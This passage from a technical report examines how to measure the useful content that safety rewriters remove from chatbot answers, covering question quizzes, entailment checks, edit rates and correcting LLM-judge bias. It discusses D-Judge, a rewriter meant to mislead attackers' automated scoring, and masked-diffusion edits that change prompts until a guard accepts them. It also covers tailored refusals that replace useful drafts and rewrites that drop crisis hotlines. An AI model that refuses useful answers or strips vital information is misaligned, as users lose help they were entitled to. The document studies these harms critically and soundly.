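- **Dialogue tracking.** A program records what a customer wants, such as the area of a restaurant and the time of a booking.

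The researchers ran each program on an English text, then on a machine translation of the same text from another language into English. They kept only the cases in which the program succeeded with the original, so that a failure with the translation would point to a translation error. Each metric then had to predict the failures by scoring the translation below a cut-off chosen on separate data.

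These are the Matthews correlations between predictions and outcomes:

| Metric | Database queries | Question answering | Dialogue tracking |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.179 | 0.121 | 0.082 |
| chrF | 0.234 | 0.127 | 0.067 |
| BERTScore | 0.205 | 0.127 | 0.071 |
| COMET-DA, an early version of COMET | 0.228 | 0.137 | 0.244 |
| UniTE, another trained metric | 0.225 | 0.012 | 0.262 |
| UniTE without a reference | 0.155 | 0.032 | 0.192 |

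Moghe and colleagues call any correlation below 0.3 negligible, and every metric fell below that. The figures are dated because the test included no LLM judges, but the individual mistakes are still instructive. One translation of a request for a United Airlines flight to New York omitted the airline, yet COMET-DA scored it 0.51, far above the cut-off of −0.028. A correct translation, "Sunday afternoon from Miami to Cleveland", scored −0.1, which is below it.

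The researchers also examined samples of COMET-DA's wrong predictions by hand. When it wrongly predicted a failure, the translation contained no error in 49 to 73 percent of cases, depending on the task. Often the translation just used different words from the reference. In the dialogues, many of the omissions that COMET-DA penalised were only pleasantries, yet it missed wrong booking times. A general quality score can't weigh omissions correctly for every task, because the same omission may be harmless in one task and make another fail. For the same reason, the weights *wᵢ* in the formula for collateral loss have to come from the user's purpose.

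One weakness of task tests is that the program may fail on a good text. One query program could not handle "direct" flights where the original had "nonstop". Such failures made up 25 percent of the errors the researchers checked for database queries, 20 percent for question answering and 5 percent for dialogue tracking.

### Asking both texts the same questions

Answering questions is a task that suits almost any informative text. Researchers gave readers comprehension tests on machine translations as early as 1993. According to Fernandes, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Understand Your Translations?*, most later abandoned the idea because people had to write the questions and check the answers. Language models can now do both, in four steps:

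1. Write questions that the source text answers.
2. Answer them from the source.
3. Answer them again from the translation alone.
4. Compare the two answers to each question and count the mismatches.

Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025), in *AskQE*, designed such a method for people who cannot read the translation. One language model splits the source into single facts, an entailment model discards any that contradict the source, and another language model writes and answers the questions. Because the questions are in English, the method first translates the translation back into English, which can introduce new errors. A safety team could skip that step. The score is

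AskQE = (1/*N*) Σ *D*(*aᵢ*, *bᵢ*)

where *N* is the number of questions, *aᵢ* is the answer from the source, *bᵢ* is the answer from the translation and *D* is their similarity, for example the share of words they have in common.

Ki and colleagues tested AskQE on biomedical translations in which professionals had marked errors. Its rank correlation with the human scores was 0.265, the highest of the metrics they compared but still low. They also had each method decide whether to accept a translation, and counted a decision as correct if it accepted translations with at most minor errors and rejected the rest:

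| Method | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| AskQE, similarity by shared words | 75.75% |
| AskQE, reject after more than five mismatches | 74.19% |
| AskQE, reject after more than three | 68.37% |
| AskQE, reject after more than one | 42.16% |
| BERTScore between the source and the back-translation | 68.85% |
| xCOMET without a reference | 63.77% |
| MetricX without a reference | 59.57% |

AskQE's lead is less impressive than it looks. It generated an average of 3.4 questions per passage, so a rule that rejects a translation only after more than five mismatches must accept almost everything. That rule was right 74 percent of the time, which suggests about three quarters of the translations were acceptable and AskQE's best result barely beats approving them all. Mismatches were also common in good translations. Translations without errors averaged only 0.736 for shared words, compared with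 0.688 for those with critical errors.

Fernandes and colleagues built a similar method, TREQA, for paragraphs of literary fiction. They measured how often it preferred the same translation as an expert, and whether it helped to show the question writer the translations first. These are the results on 180 examples without a reference translation:

| Model that wrote the questions | Without seeing the translations | After seeing them |
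|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 43.9% | 56.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 56.1% | 55.0% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 57.8% | 46.7% |

Guessing would score 50 percent, and xCOMET scored 55.6. With so few examples, chance can easily move a result by 4 points, so the table doesn't show that TREQA beats xCOMET. With a reference translation, TREQA scored between 58.3 and 65.0 percent, and COMET scored 62.2.

Showing the translations to the model that wrote the questions also biased its answers. It was supposed to take the correct answers from the original text but often copied them from whichever translation came first. Accuracy rose sharply when the better translation was first and fell below chance when the worse one was. Fernandes and colleagues corrected this by having a model answer the questions again from the original. A safety team can avoid the problem by writing its questions before it has a rewrite.

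### Questions about paraphrases

Neither method was a test within one language. Ranum, Fish and colleagues (2026) come closer in *Beyond BLEU*, which develops a question-based metric for sign language translation but first tries it on ordinary written sentences and their paraphrases. The questions are multiple choice, with five possible answers and a "not stated" option so that the model doesn't have to guess.

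They also filter the questions, keeping only those that a model can answer with the original text but not without it, since a question answerable from general knowledge doesn't test the text. They discard questions with more than one correct option.

In one test, the sentences in each pair shared most of their words, but only some pairs had the same meaning. Averaged over seven languages, the metric scored a true paraphrase above a pair with a changed meaning 83 percent of the time, compared with 61 percent for BLEU. In English, true paraphrases averaged 95.4 percent correct answers. Pairs with a changed meaning still averaged 55.7 percent, because the change affected only one or two parts of the sentence and the other questions could still be answered. A team that reports only an average could therefore give a fairly good score to a sentence that the rewrite made false.

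When Ranum and colleagues generated new questions for the same translations, about a quarter of the questions changed, but a system's average typically moved by only 0.1 to 0.3 percentage points. If a single answer is tested with only a few questions, replacing a quarter of them could change the result much more.

### The tenant's answer as a quiz

With one question for each permitted statement, the tenant's quiz looks like this:

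| Question | Answer from the draft | Answer from the rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| How long does the landlord have to return the deposit? | 30 days | A reasonable time |
| When is there an exception? | If the landlord has sent an itemised list of deductions | Not stated |
| What should the letter cite? | The lease | The lease |
| What should the tenant keep? | Proof of posting | Proof of posting |
| Which court can hear the case? | The small-claims court, up to a certain sum | The small-claims court, up to a certain sum |

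Two of the five answers differ, so the loss is 0.4, the same as the collateral loss with equal weights. The two figures match only because each statement has one question. If a model had written two questions about the deadline, three of six answers would differ and the loss would be 0.5. The number of questions per statement acts as a weight, so the team should set it deliberately.

Questions about disallowed statements, such as "What is the landlord's home address?", belong in a separate list, because a rewrite fails if it still gives the draft's answer. To find unwanted additions, the team can write questions from the rewrite and try to answer them from the draft.

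The team also needs to compare numbers in the answers exactly. If it scored answers by shared words, a rewrite that said "60 days" instead of "30 days" would get half credit for a dangerous error. A simple program can do part of this comparison. *Rewrite What Matters* (2026), which tests a rewriter for maths problems, reports how many of the key numbers remain and whether currency and percentage signs are kept. Such a check would detect the missing "30" in the tenant's rewrite, but it might also flag a rewrite that correctly said "thirty days", and it would miss the lost exception.

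The empty-page filter may delete useful questions. A language model may be able to answer, without seeing the text, that people should keep proof of posting. The filter would then delete that question, although the tenant may not know the answer. It would be safer to keep the question and require the model to quote the passage that contains the answer.

A harder quiz would require the tenant to use the information. Suppose the 30 days run from the day the tenant moves out, which was 1 March. Only a reader of the draft could work out that the deadline is 31 March. One group could take such a quiz with the rewrite, and another with the draft after someone has cut its disallowed statements. The difference between their scores would measure what readers lost, including losses from text that is complete but hard to follow.

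Some evidence suggests that testing a rewrite with questions is stricter than asking whether its meaning is the same. In *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training* (2026), three annotators checked exam questions that a program had rewritten in another format. They judged that 97.83 percent kept their meaning, but only 91.67 percent still had the same correct answer. Exam questions are unusually sensitive to small changes, so the gap may be smaller for ordinary advice.

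### Entailment in both directions

An entailment model can compare the texts without any questions. *D-Judge* (Gong, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a rewriter that rewords chatbot answers to mislead attackers' automated scoring while keeping the meaning the same. An entailment model checks that the rewrite follows from the draft, to catch additions, and that the draft follows from the rewrite, to catch omissions. If either check fails, the system generates another rewrite, up to five times.

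Gong and colleagues compared the check with human judgments of 100 rewrites. Annotators saw the prompt, the original answer and the rewrite, and decided whether the rewrite gave the same amount of actionable information. The published percentages correspond to these counts:

| | People: same information | People: not the same |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment check accepts | 54 | 6 |
| Entailment check rejects | 21 | 19 |

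The check judged 73 of the 100 rewrites correctly. Accepting every rewrite would have been correct for 75, but would have let through all 25 faulty ones instead of 6. The check is useful as a filter, although it also rejected 21 good rewrites. It missed about a quarter of the faulty ones, and because there were only 25, the true miss rate could be from about 10 to 45 percent.

Gong and colleagues conclude that entailment is more reliable than a similarity score based on embeddings, but their sample is too small to establish that. Each method accepted 60 rewrites, and people agreed with 54 of those accepted by entailment and 53 of those accepted by the embedding method.

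Repeated attempts can also weaken the check. Suppose a draft is so difficult that every rewrite is faulty, and each has a 24 percent chance of passing. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of five passes is 1 − 0.76⁵, or about 75 percent. Retrying until a rewrite passes selects for faults that the check misses, much as selection by metric does.

D-Judge is not supposed to remove any content, so it can compare whole answers. A rewriter that removes an insult and a home address would always fail this comparison, so a safety team has to limit the check to the permitted statements.

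### Two rewriters, the same answers

Gong and colleagues also measured how rewriting affects ordinary answers. They compared D-Judge with an earlier rewriter, Aligner, on answers from GPT-4. Aligner, which Ji, Chen and colleagues describe in *Aligner* (2024), is a small model that takes the user's question and the original answer and writes a corrected answer. Its developers first trained it to copy answers unchanged, then to imitate corrections by people and larger models.

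One of the two tests was MT-Bench. According to *GATEAU* (2024), it has 80 multi-turn questions, and an LLM judge scores the answer in each turn from 1 to 10. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) found that, leaving out ties, GPT-4 agreed with people 85 percent of the time about which of two answers was better. People agreed with each other 81 percent of the time.

| Category | GPT-4's answers | After Aligner | After D-Judge |
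|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 8.55 | 8.35 | 8.70 |
| Extraction | 9.38 | 7.40 | 8.95 |
| Humanities | 9.95 | 9.70 | 8.65 |
| Maths | 6.80 | 6.45 | 6.80 |
| Reasoning | 9.00 | 7.75 | 8.05 |
| Roleplay | 8.90 | 8.40 | 8.20 |
| Science and technology | 9.70 | 9.20 | 9.10 |
| Writing | 9.65 | 8.45 | 8.25 |
| Average | 8.99 | 8.21 | 8.34 |

The two averages differ by only 0.13, but the category scores show different kinds of damage. Aligner lost almost 2 points on extraction, which requires pulling specific facts out of a text, while D-Judge lost less than half a point. Without extraction, Aligner would have the higher average, 8.33 to 8.25. Extraction is also the category most like the tenant's problem, since an answer with one wrong or missing detail may be useless.

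*Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced the other test, IFEval, to avoid both human and LLM judges. Its 541 prompts contain 25 types of instruction that a simple program can check, such as a word limit, a required keyword or a ban on commas. A prompt counts as correct only if the answer follows every instruction in it. The strict score checks the answer as it stands. The loose score also accepts an answer that passes after the program removes its first line, its last line or formatting such as bold text.

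| Share of instructions followed | GPT-4's answers | After Aligner | After D-Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| All instructions in a prompt, strict | 0.77 | 0.39 | 0.77 |
| All instructions in a prompt, loose | 0.80 | 0.41 | 0.79 |
| Single instructions, strict | 0.84 | 0.49 | 0.83 |
| Single instructions, loose | 0.86 | 0.50 | 0.85 |

The LLM judge gives the rewriters nearly the same scores, but D-Judge's answers meet all the instructions about twice as often. Aligner broke at least one instruction in about half of the answers that had been correct, even though its input included the user's request. Aligner's loose scores are hardly better than its strict ones, so added opening sentences or bold text explain few of its failures.

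IFEval mostly checks form. A rewriter could replace "30 days" with "a reasonable time" in every answer and still respect the word limits, so D-Judge's score of 0.77 doesn't show that it preserved the content. But a broken instruction matters to a user who needed valid code or a text under 200 words, and an LLM judge can evidently miss it.

Gong and colleagues warn that MT-Bench may underrate D-Judge because they trained D-Judge to change how judge models react to an answer. This is plausible and might explain why D-Judge lost 1.30 points in the humanities while Aligner lost only 0.25. But the explanation also favors their own system, and IFEval measures something else, so it can't confirm the explanation. People would have to rate the same answers to settle the question.

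### When a rewrite helps the reader

Rewriting does not have to reduce usefulness. *Measuring and Reducing Unusable Replies of LLM Agents* (Jiang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) studies the messages that AI agents send after a long task. Many of these messages mention files, labels or results that the user has never seen. To detect them, a language model lists the questions a user would need answered to understand the reply. It then looks for the answers in the reply and in everything the user has seen, and must quote the passage it relies on. A reply fails if the model cannot find an answer to one of the questions, or if the reply is in the wrong language or does not address the request.

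On 300 replies, the model agreed with the majority of five annotators 82 percent of the time, about as well as individual annotators agreed with the others. The researchers then had a second language model rewrite 256 replies:

| | Original replies | Rewrites |
|---|---|---|
| Replies that fail, according to the model | 52% | 36% |
| Average share of annotators who fail a reply (83 pairs) | 52% | 32% |
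| Factual errors per reply | 0.73 | 0.54 |
| Omitted key results per reply | 0.68 | 0.59 |

The annotators didn't know which version they were reading. Omissions fell because the rewriter could restore missing results from the full record of the agent's work. A safety rewriter that sees only the draft can't restore results the draft leaves out.

This reader test would catch only half of the tenant's problem. A reader who sees "a reasonable time" can ask how long that is and find no answer in the rewrite, but a reader who sees only the rewrite wouldn't know to ask about the missing exception. Jiang and colleagues therefore counted omissions separately by comparing each reply with the work record, and a safety team would likewise have to compare each rewrite with the draft.

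### Harmless prompts and flagged answers

Most prompts in MT-Bench and IFEval are harmless, so few of their answers would trigger a safety filter. The scores for D-Judge and Aligner show how much quality is lost when a system rewrites every answer. A system that rewrites only flagged answers, like the one Hu and colleagues tested, would leave nearly every benchmark answer unchanged and score almost the same as GPT-4 alone, even if it ruined every answer it rewrote.

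The loss could be larger for flagged answers, because the rewriter has to change more, or rewriting could improve them. Ji and colleagues reported that Aligner made GPT-4's answers more helpful by an average of 17.5 percent across two sets of safety-related questions. They attribute part of such gains to the rewriter adding information where the original model had been too cautious. The same rewriter halved GPT-4's score on IFEval. These results do not contradict each other, because the prompts and measures differ, but a company cannot use either to determine how much its own flagged answers lose. To measure that, it needs a quiz about the permitted content of drafts that its own filter has flagged.

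## Studies of moderation systems that rewrite answers

Hu and colleagues followed flagged answers through their rewriting system to see what the user finally received. They did not test anyone's understanding of the content, but their counts show that how much a rewrite seems to help or harm depends strongly on what it is compared with.

### Where to put the filter

Most of the study compares different positions for the safety filter. Trained annotators wrote 1,250 English prompts about sexual content, hate, violence and self-harm, at four levels of severity. GPT-4 or GPT-5.1 answered each prompt. People then labelled the prompts and answers for harm and rated each answer's relevance from 1 to 3. A second, public test used 5,654 prompts from ToxicChat, a collection of messages people had sent to chatbots. GPT-5 answered these, and language models did the grading.

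The study has two main measures. *Usefulness* is the share of all turns in which the user sees a harmless answer with a relevance of at least 2. *Harmful exposure* is the share of all turns in which the user sees a harmful answer. A blocked turn counts as neither useful nor harmful. A refusal that refers to the user's request can count as useful, but a stock refusal can't, because it gets a relevance of 1.

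| Configuration | Usefulness, internal test | Harmful exposure, internal test | Usefulness, ToxicChat | Harmful exposure, ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 94.00% | 3.68% | 95.79% | 1.33% |
| Filter the prompt | 47.84% | 1.28% | 84.31% | 0.28% |
| Filter the answer | 85.68% | 2.40% | 92.55% | 0.62% |
| Filter both | 45.84% | 0.96% | 83.20% | 0.19% |
| Filter the answer and rewrite flagged ones | 95.04% | 2.40% | 95.99% | 0.62% |

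Filtering prompts reduces usefulness so much because the models already responded safely to most harmful prompts. In the internal test, 581 of the 618 harmful prompts received a harmless answer, and a prompt filter blocks many of those prompts.

Hu and colleagues advise setting a limit on harmful exposure and choosing the most useful configuration within it. Rewriting doesn't help a team whose limit is below 2.40 percent. The filter never flagged the 30 harmful answers that users saw in the internal test, so the rewriter never received them. The study also didn't combine rewriting with a prompt filter.

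The internal test contains far more harmful material than ordinary traffic. When the researchers replayed 150,454 inputs from a live product, the answer filter blocked only 0.11 percent of turns.

### The same rewrites against two baselines

Rewriting raised usefulness in the internal test by 9.36 percentage points over blocking, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 7.8 to 11.0. But the published rates also allow a comparison with the drafts:

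| | Internal test | ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that the filter flagged | 120 | 230 |
| Useful if the system blocks them all | 0 | 0 |
| Useful if the system shows the drafts | 104 | 183 |
| Useful after rewriting | 117 | 194 |

In the internal test, rewriting produced 117 more useful answers than blocking, but only 13 more than showing the drafts unchanged. For ToxicChat, the gains were 194 and 11. Most of the gain over blocking came from undoing the filter's mistakes. People had judged 104 of the 120 flagged drafts in the internal test harmless and relevant. By those labels, the 104 drafts needed no rewriting, and any permitted content the rewriter dropped from them was collateral loss.

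The usefulness measure doesn't capture that loss, because it scores a rewrite that keeps half of a good draft the same as one that keeps everything. People judged all 117 internal rewrites that reached the user to be safe and relevant. Since this score is already perfect, it can't show whether another rewriter preserves more. Even with no harmful text among the 117, the true rate of harmful rewrites could still be about 2.5 percent.

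Many of the useful results were refusals rather than rewrites. A router first sends each flagged answer to be replaced with either a refusal tailored to the request or a substantive rewrite. In the internal test, it sent 83 of the 120 to refusal and 37 to rewriting, so at least 80 of the 117 useful results were refusals. For ToxicChat, it sent 84 of 230 to refusal, and an LLM judge found that 31 of the other 146 outputs also declined the request. That leaves 115 actual rewrites, so at least 79 of the 194 useful results were refusals.

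Such a replacement can remove useful information. In one case, a user claimed that Hindus were less successful because they were unintelligent. The draft rejected the claim, explained that it had no scientific basis and named real causes of differences between groups, such as access to education and discrimination. The filter flagged this answer, and the system replaced it with a short refusal that cited a policy and suggested a fairer topic.

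Human raters gave both versions the top mark for relevance. The refusal is better than a block message because the user learns what was wrong with the claim and gets a suggestion. It is as useful as the draft but leaves out nearly all of the draft's explanation.

### The review of 109 examples

Hu and colleagues also read 109 of their system's outputs:

| | Examples | Average length of draft | Average length of output |
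|---|---|---|---|
| Substantive rewrites | 37 | 382 words | 248 words |
| Tailored refusals | 72 | 326 words | 61 words |

The substantive rewrites kept a part of the request that was harmless or that the system could redirect, and replaced specific terms with general ones. In one example, a user asked about dating apps for people with particular sexual interests and about the apps' paid features. The rewrite removed the app names and feature comparison and used the phrase "alternative lifestyles", but kept advice about protecting one's identity and meeting in public. The raters counted it as useful, although it no longer helped the user choose an app.

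The public version's training helps explain this vagueness. The developers optimised the rewriter's prompts with a reward that gave 60 percent of its weight to passing the filter, 30 percent to relevance and 10 percent to a separate check for harm. As with PolicyMem, no part of the reward was for preserving the draft.

The most worrying losses occurred in outputs related to self-harm, some of which omitted a hotline or other crisis resources from the draft. The researchers did not keep a count of the cases in which such information could have been lost, so they say the review cannot estimate how common these omissions are, and they don't treat the 109 examples as a representative sample. The finding still matters because an output can receive perfect harm and relevance scores even when the hotline is missing.

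For the public test, the researchers compared rewrites with drafts automatically. Their average embedding similarity was 0.52, excluding covert refusals. A version without a router averaged 0.44 but produced 200 useful answers, compared with 194 with the router. Embedding similarity is a poor measure of collateral loss, but these figures suggest that a rewriter can move further from the draft while its usefulness score rises.

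Other studies of rewriting guards leave the comparison out. Huang, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Research with Open-Domain Evaluation and Multi-Stage Guardrails for Safety*, built a guard that redacts unsafe parts of research reports written by AI agents and then grades the reports for qualities such as depth and breadth. Average grades rose when they added guards. But their full system also screens the prompt, the research plan and the sources, and the same guard that edits the report grades it. Readers can't tell from a higher grade what the redaction removed.

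### Counting the edits

A simple way to compare a rewrite with its draft is to count how much the rewriter changed. Translation researchers have a standard measure for this, the *translation edit rate* (TER), which Snover, Dorr and colleagues (2006), in *A Study of Translation Edit Rate with Targeted Human Annotation*, define as

TER = number of edits / number of words in the reference

An edit inserts, deletes or replaces one word, or moves a run of words. Each edit counts as 1, however important the word is or however far the run moves. If there are several references, the number of edits is divided by their average length.

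In one published example of translation edit rate (TER), the reference reads "Saudi Arabia denied this week information published in the American New York Times". The translation reads "This week the Saudis denied information published in the New York Times". Matching the reference takes one move, two replacements and one insertion, so the TER is 4/13, or 31 percent. But the only content missing from the translation is the word "American".

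Snover and colleagues proposed a *human-targeted* edit rate (HTER) to avoid penalising harmless differences. A person makes the fewest changes needed for the translation to be fluent and have the right meaning, and the corrected version becomes the reference. For 100 Arabic sentences translated into English by two systems, the average rate was 49.6 percent with four ordinary references and 33.5 percent with HTER, so about a third of the apparent errors were differences in wording. The corrections took 3 to 7 minutes per sentence.

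A safety team could use TER between the draft and the rewrite to measure how heavily the rewriter edits. For a version of HTER, a person would repair the rewrite until it again conveyed every permitted statement, without restoring anything disallowed. In the tenant's answer, changing "a reasonable time" back to "30 days" takes three edits. If the exception for itemised deductions is 12 words long, restoring it takes 12 more. The exception would then account for 80 percent of the measured damage only because it is longer.

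### Why few edits can do great damage

Suppose the tenant's draft contains the sentence "The landlord may not keep the deposit after 30 days." If a rewriter deletes "not", it reverses the advice with one edit to ten words, an edit rate of 0.1. Rewording the sentence as "After 30 days, the landlord has no right to keep the deposit" preserves the advice but takes five edits, a rate of 0.5.

Real translations show the same problem. In *MLQE-PE* (Fomicheva, Sun and colleagues, 2020), people rated and corrected the same translations. In one Chinese translation, a man in a cage rubs a rusted "pub" instead of "bars". The HTER was only 0.33 because the sentence was easy to repair, but raters gave it 33 out of 100. Another translation kept the meaning but sounded too literal. The editor rewrote it so thoroughly that its HTER was 1.00, but raters gave it 73.

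Across ten language pairs, the correlation between HTER and the ratings ranged from −0.76 (Romanian to English) to −0.14 (English to Japanese). A perfect match would be −1, since more edits should mean a lower rating. HTER and the ratings agreed much better when averaged over whole language pairs than on single sentences.

Graham, Baldwin and colleagues (2016), in *Is all that Glitters in Machine Translation Quality Estimation really Gold?*, found a closer relationship between HTER and adequacy ratings, with correlations from 0.54 to 0.78 in absolute value across nine language pairs. They averaged at least 15 ratings for each translation, compared with six in the other study, which removes more of the noise. They still recommended rating adequacy directly instead of using HTER as the standard.

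HTER also depends on the editor. In *Machine Translation and Post-Editing* (2026), the average rate was more than 10 points higher for experts in language technology than for translators. A company could therefore appear to lose less meaning by hiring editors who make fewer changes.

A rewrite with no edits has lost no meaning, which is the one firm conclusion that edit rates support. Edit rates can also save annotators time. If the rewriter changed only two sentences of a long answer, annotators can start with those, provided they also check whether the changes affect the meaning of the rest.

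### The WMT correction task

If heavy editing is risky, a natural response is to tell the rewriter exactly where the problem is and ask it to change nothing else. WMT tested this idea in 2025. Lavie and colleagues gave teams 6,000 translations in six language pairs, each with a quality score and marked error locations, and asked for corrections with as few changes as possible. The organisers measured the improvement, ΔCOMET, as the corrected version's score minus the original's, and divided it by the amount of editing:

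gain-to-edit ratio = ΔCOMET / TER

TER here compares the correction with the original translation. Dividing the published gains by the ratios gives the approximate edit rates in the last column:

| System | How it corrected | Average ΔCOMET | Edits per word |
|---|---|---|---|
| SurreyPAI-S1 | Retranslated, using the quality information | +0.020 | 1.3 |
| Phrase-S1 | Reasoned about the corrections and improved fluency | +0.003 | 0.5 |
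| Baseline-S2 | Corrected with the help of automatic quality information | 0.000 | 0.2 |
| Pacifico | Explained the errors, then corrected them | −0.006 | 0.25 |
| Phrase-S3 | Corrected only errors | −0.006 | 0.3 |
| SurreyPAI-S2 | Blanked out the marked words and filled the gaps | −0.011 | 1.5 |

The winning system made many changes despite the request for few, while the systems that edited lightly either left average translation quality unchanged or lowered it slightly. Filling in blanks, which sounds like the most careful method, came last, and its edit rate suggests that it changed far more than the marked words.

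The organisers conclude that minimal editing is hard even with information about quality, but the correction systems may have failed partly because the error locations were wrong. A program had produced those locations, and such programs are unreliable. In a companion test that year, the best one averaged an F1 score of 13 percent for locating errors, while a second human annotator averaged 47 percent.

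The scoring was also weak, because ΔCOMET came from CometKiwi-22, which was barely informative for ranking translation systems in the same campaign, and no one rated the corrections by hand. The winner's corrections still improved the translations slightly by BLEURT, another trained metric, but made them worse by character and word overlap with the reference.

The ratio can also mislead. SurreyPAI-S2 lost more quality than Pacifico, but its ratio looks better (−0.007 against −0.033) because dividing a negative gain by a larger number of edits brings the result closer to zero. A safety team that uses such a ratio should also report the gain and the edit rate.

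### Replacing only the words that trigger the verdict

Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, apply the idea of targeted edits to safety. Their guard, LLaDA-Guard, is a masked diffusion model, a language model that can fill in missing words anywhere in a text by using the words on both sides. To judge a text, it compares how well the labels "unsafe" and "safe" explain the words:

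*s* = log *p*(text | unsafe) − log *p*(text | safe)

If *s* is positive, the guard classifies the text as unsafe. To find the words responsible, it masks one word at a time and measures how far *s* falls. It then masks the most influential words and fills the gaps as though the text were safe. Another guard model, Qwen3Guard 8B, checks the result, and the process continues until that model accepts the text or the budget runs out.

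The budget limits how many tokens (words or parts of words) the system may mask and replace. The system made 37.6 percent of the texts acceptable to Qwen3Guard with the smallest of five budgets and 60.7 percent with the largest. At the largest budget, the rate differed between the three test sets: 99 percent for XSTest, 55 percent for ToxicChat and 17 percent for a set from OpenAI. These figures average 57.0, which doesn't quite match the published 60.7.

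The texts were users' prompts, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method would repair a chatbot's answers. The researchers also didn't measure whether the new prompts kept any of the original meaning. They counted a conversion as a success if Qwen3Guard accepted it, regardless of what the new text was about. Lek and colleagues call the experiment a proof of concept.

Their example shows why the omission matters. The system changed "describe the best ways to cause the end of the world" to "describe the best ways to understand the concept of the universe". It replaced only 3 of 11 words, an edit rate of 0.27, but this changed the subject of the prompt, so a user who wanted ideas for a novel would get an introduction to cosmology instead.

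Filling gaps carries an extra risk in answers. If the model masks the landlord's home address and has to replace it, it may invent another address, and the tenant's letter would go to a stranger. Deleting the address would be safer, even though both changes affect the same words.

### When a shorter answer loses nothing

Large edits and large cuts can also be harmless. Suppose the tenant's draft says "It is very important to keep in mind that you should always write to the landlord and that, when you write, you should cite the lease." A rewriter could cut this to "Write to the landlord and cite the lease." This deletes 18 of the 26 words (an edit rate of 0.69) but keeps both pieces of advice, and the tenant may be more likely to follow them.

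In Hu and colleagues' substantive rewrites, the average length fell from 382 to 248 words, but this 35 percent drop doesn't measure how much meaning was lost. The rewriter may have removed mostly repetition if the drafts were padded, or a third of the advice or more if they were dense. The missing crisis resources prove that some cuts removed content, but a hotline number is only a few words long, so losing it hardly affects the average length. Finding out how much meaning the other cuts removed would require measuring the collateral loss in each of the 37 rewrites.

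## Estimating the average cost from a small human sample

A company also needs to know how much usefulness its answers lose on average when the safety layer rewrites them, and it can rarely pay people to read more than a few hundred. An LLM judge can score every answer, but its scores may be systematically too high or too low. Statisticians can combine the two by using the human ratings to correct the judge's bias and the judge's scores to reduce the random error that comes from a small human sample.

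### Correcting the judge

Suppose a safety layer rewrote 20,000 answers last month. The loss for each one is the helpfulness score of the draft minus that of the rewrite, on a 100-point scale. An LLM judge estimates the loss for all 20,000, and people rate a random 400. These are the invented results:

| | All 20,000 rewrites | The 400 that people rated |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss according to the judge | 9 | 10 |
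| Average loss according to people | Unknown | 16 |

On the sample, the judge's average is 6 points too low. Adding those 6 points to its average for all rewrites gives an estimate of 15. As a formula,

*θ̂* = (1/*N*) Σ *fᵢ* + (1/*n*) Σ (*Yⱼ* − *fⱼ*)

where *f* is the judge's score and *Y* is the human score. The first sum runs over all *N* rewrites and the second over the *n* that people rated.

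The estimate is *unbiased*, which means that if the company drew many such samples, the estimates would average out to the figure people would give after rating all 20,000 rewrites. Every rewrite has the same chance of selection in a random sample, so over many samples the judge's sample averages would also average out to its score over all rewrites. The judge's two averages therefore cancel in expectation and leave the human average. This holds even if the judge's scores are random or backwards, though a poor judge can make the estimate noisier.

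The company must not use the 400 ratings to train the judge or adjust its prompt, because the judge would look more accurate on the sample than it is elsewhere. The formula also doesn't correct the annotators' mistakes, so if they overlook missing exceptions, the estimate won't include them either.

### How much a judge helps

The same estimate can be written with a weight *λ* on the judge:

*θ̂* = *Ȳ* + *λ* (*f̄*(all) − *f̄*(sample))

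Here *Ȳ* is the human average and *f̄* is the judge's average. The judge's scores suggest that the 400 rewrites were 1 point worse than usual, so the formula lowers the human average of 16 by *λ* points. The formula above is the case *λ* = 1, and when *λ* = 0 the judge's scores have no effect.

Giving the judge's scores full weight (*λ* = 1) can make the estimate less precise. Suppose 400 human scores have a standard deviation of 30 points. The standard error of their average, which is the typical size of its sampling error, is then 30/√400, or 1.5 points. If the judge's scores vary just as much and correlate with human scores at only 0.4, setting *λ* to 1 raises the standard error to 1.64 points.

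The best weight is *λ* = *ρσ_Y*/*σ_f*, where *ρ* is the correlation between the judge's scores and the human scores, and *σ_Y* and *σ_f* are their standard deviations. When there are many more rewrites than ratings, the variance (the square of the standard error) becomes

Var(*θ̂*) = (*σ_Y*²/*n*) (1 − *ρ*²)

The judge therefore cuts the variance by the square of the correlation:

| Correlation with human scores | Standard error with 400 ratings | 95% margin of error | Ratings needed for a standard error of 1.5 |
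|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.50 | ±2.9 | 400 |
| 0.2 | 1.47 | ±2.9 | 384 |
| 0.4 | 1.37 | ±2.7 | 336 |
| 0.6 | 1.20 | ±2.4 | 256 |
| 0.8 | 0.90 | ±1.8 | 144 |

A judge with a correlation of 0.4 reduces the number of human ratings needed by 16 percent, while one with 0.8 reduces it by 64 percent. The reduction also depends on having many unrated answers. If the safety layer had rewritten only 800 answers and people had rated half of them, the judge would cut the variance by half as much.

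This correlation is between scores for single answers, so a judge that is excellent at ranking whole systems may save little work.

### Savings in practice

In *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation*, Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang (2018) applied the weighted version to summaries and answers to questions. They collected about 10,000 human judgments and combined them with older metrics such as BLEU. Adding the metrics reduced the number of judgments needed by only 7 to 13 percent. Chaganty and colleagues also proved that no unbiased method using the same information can guarantee a lower variance.

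Part of the problem was disagreement among annotators. If *σ_f̄*² is the variance in true quality between answers and *σₐ*² is the variance between different people's ratings of the same answer, the variance of the estimate is

(*σ_f̄*² (1 − *r*²) + *σₐ*²) / *n*

where *r* is the metric's correlation with the average of many people's ratings. The metric reduces only the first term. For most of their rating questions, the two variances were about equal, so even a perfect metric would have saved only about half of the ratings. Its correlation with single ratings could not have exceeded 0.71, which puts the last row of the table above out of reach.

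Asking people to correct a summary instead of rating it cut the ratio of annotator variance to quality variance from 1.00 to 0.36. But a correction cost about 40 cents and a rating 15 cents, and the amount of editing is not the same as overall quality.

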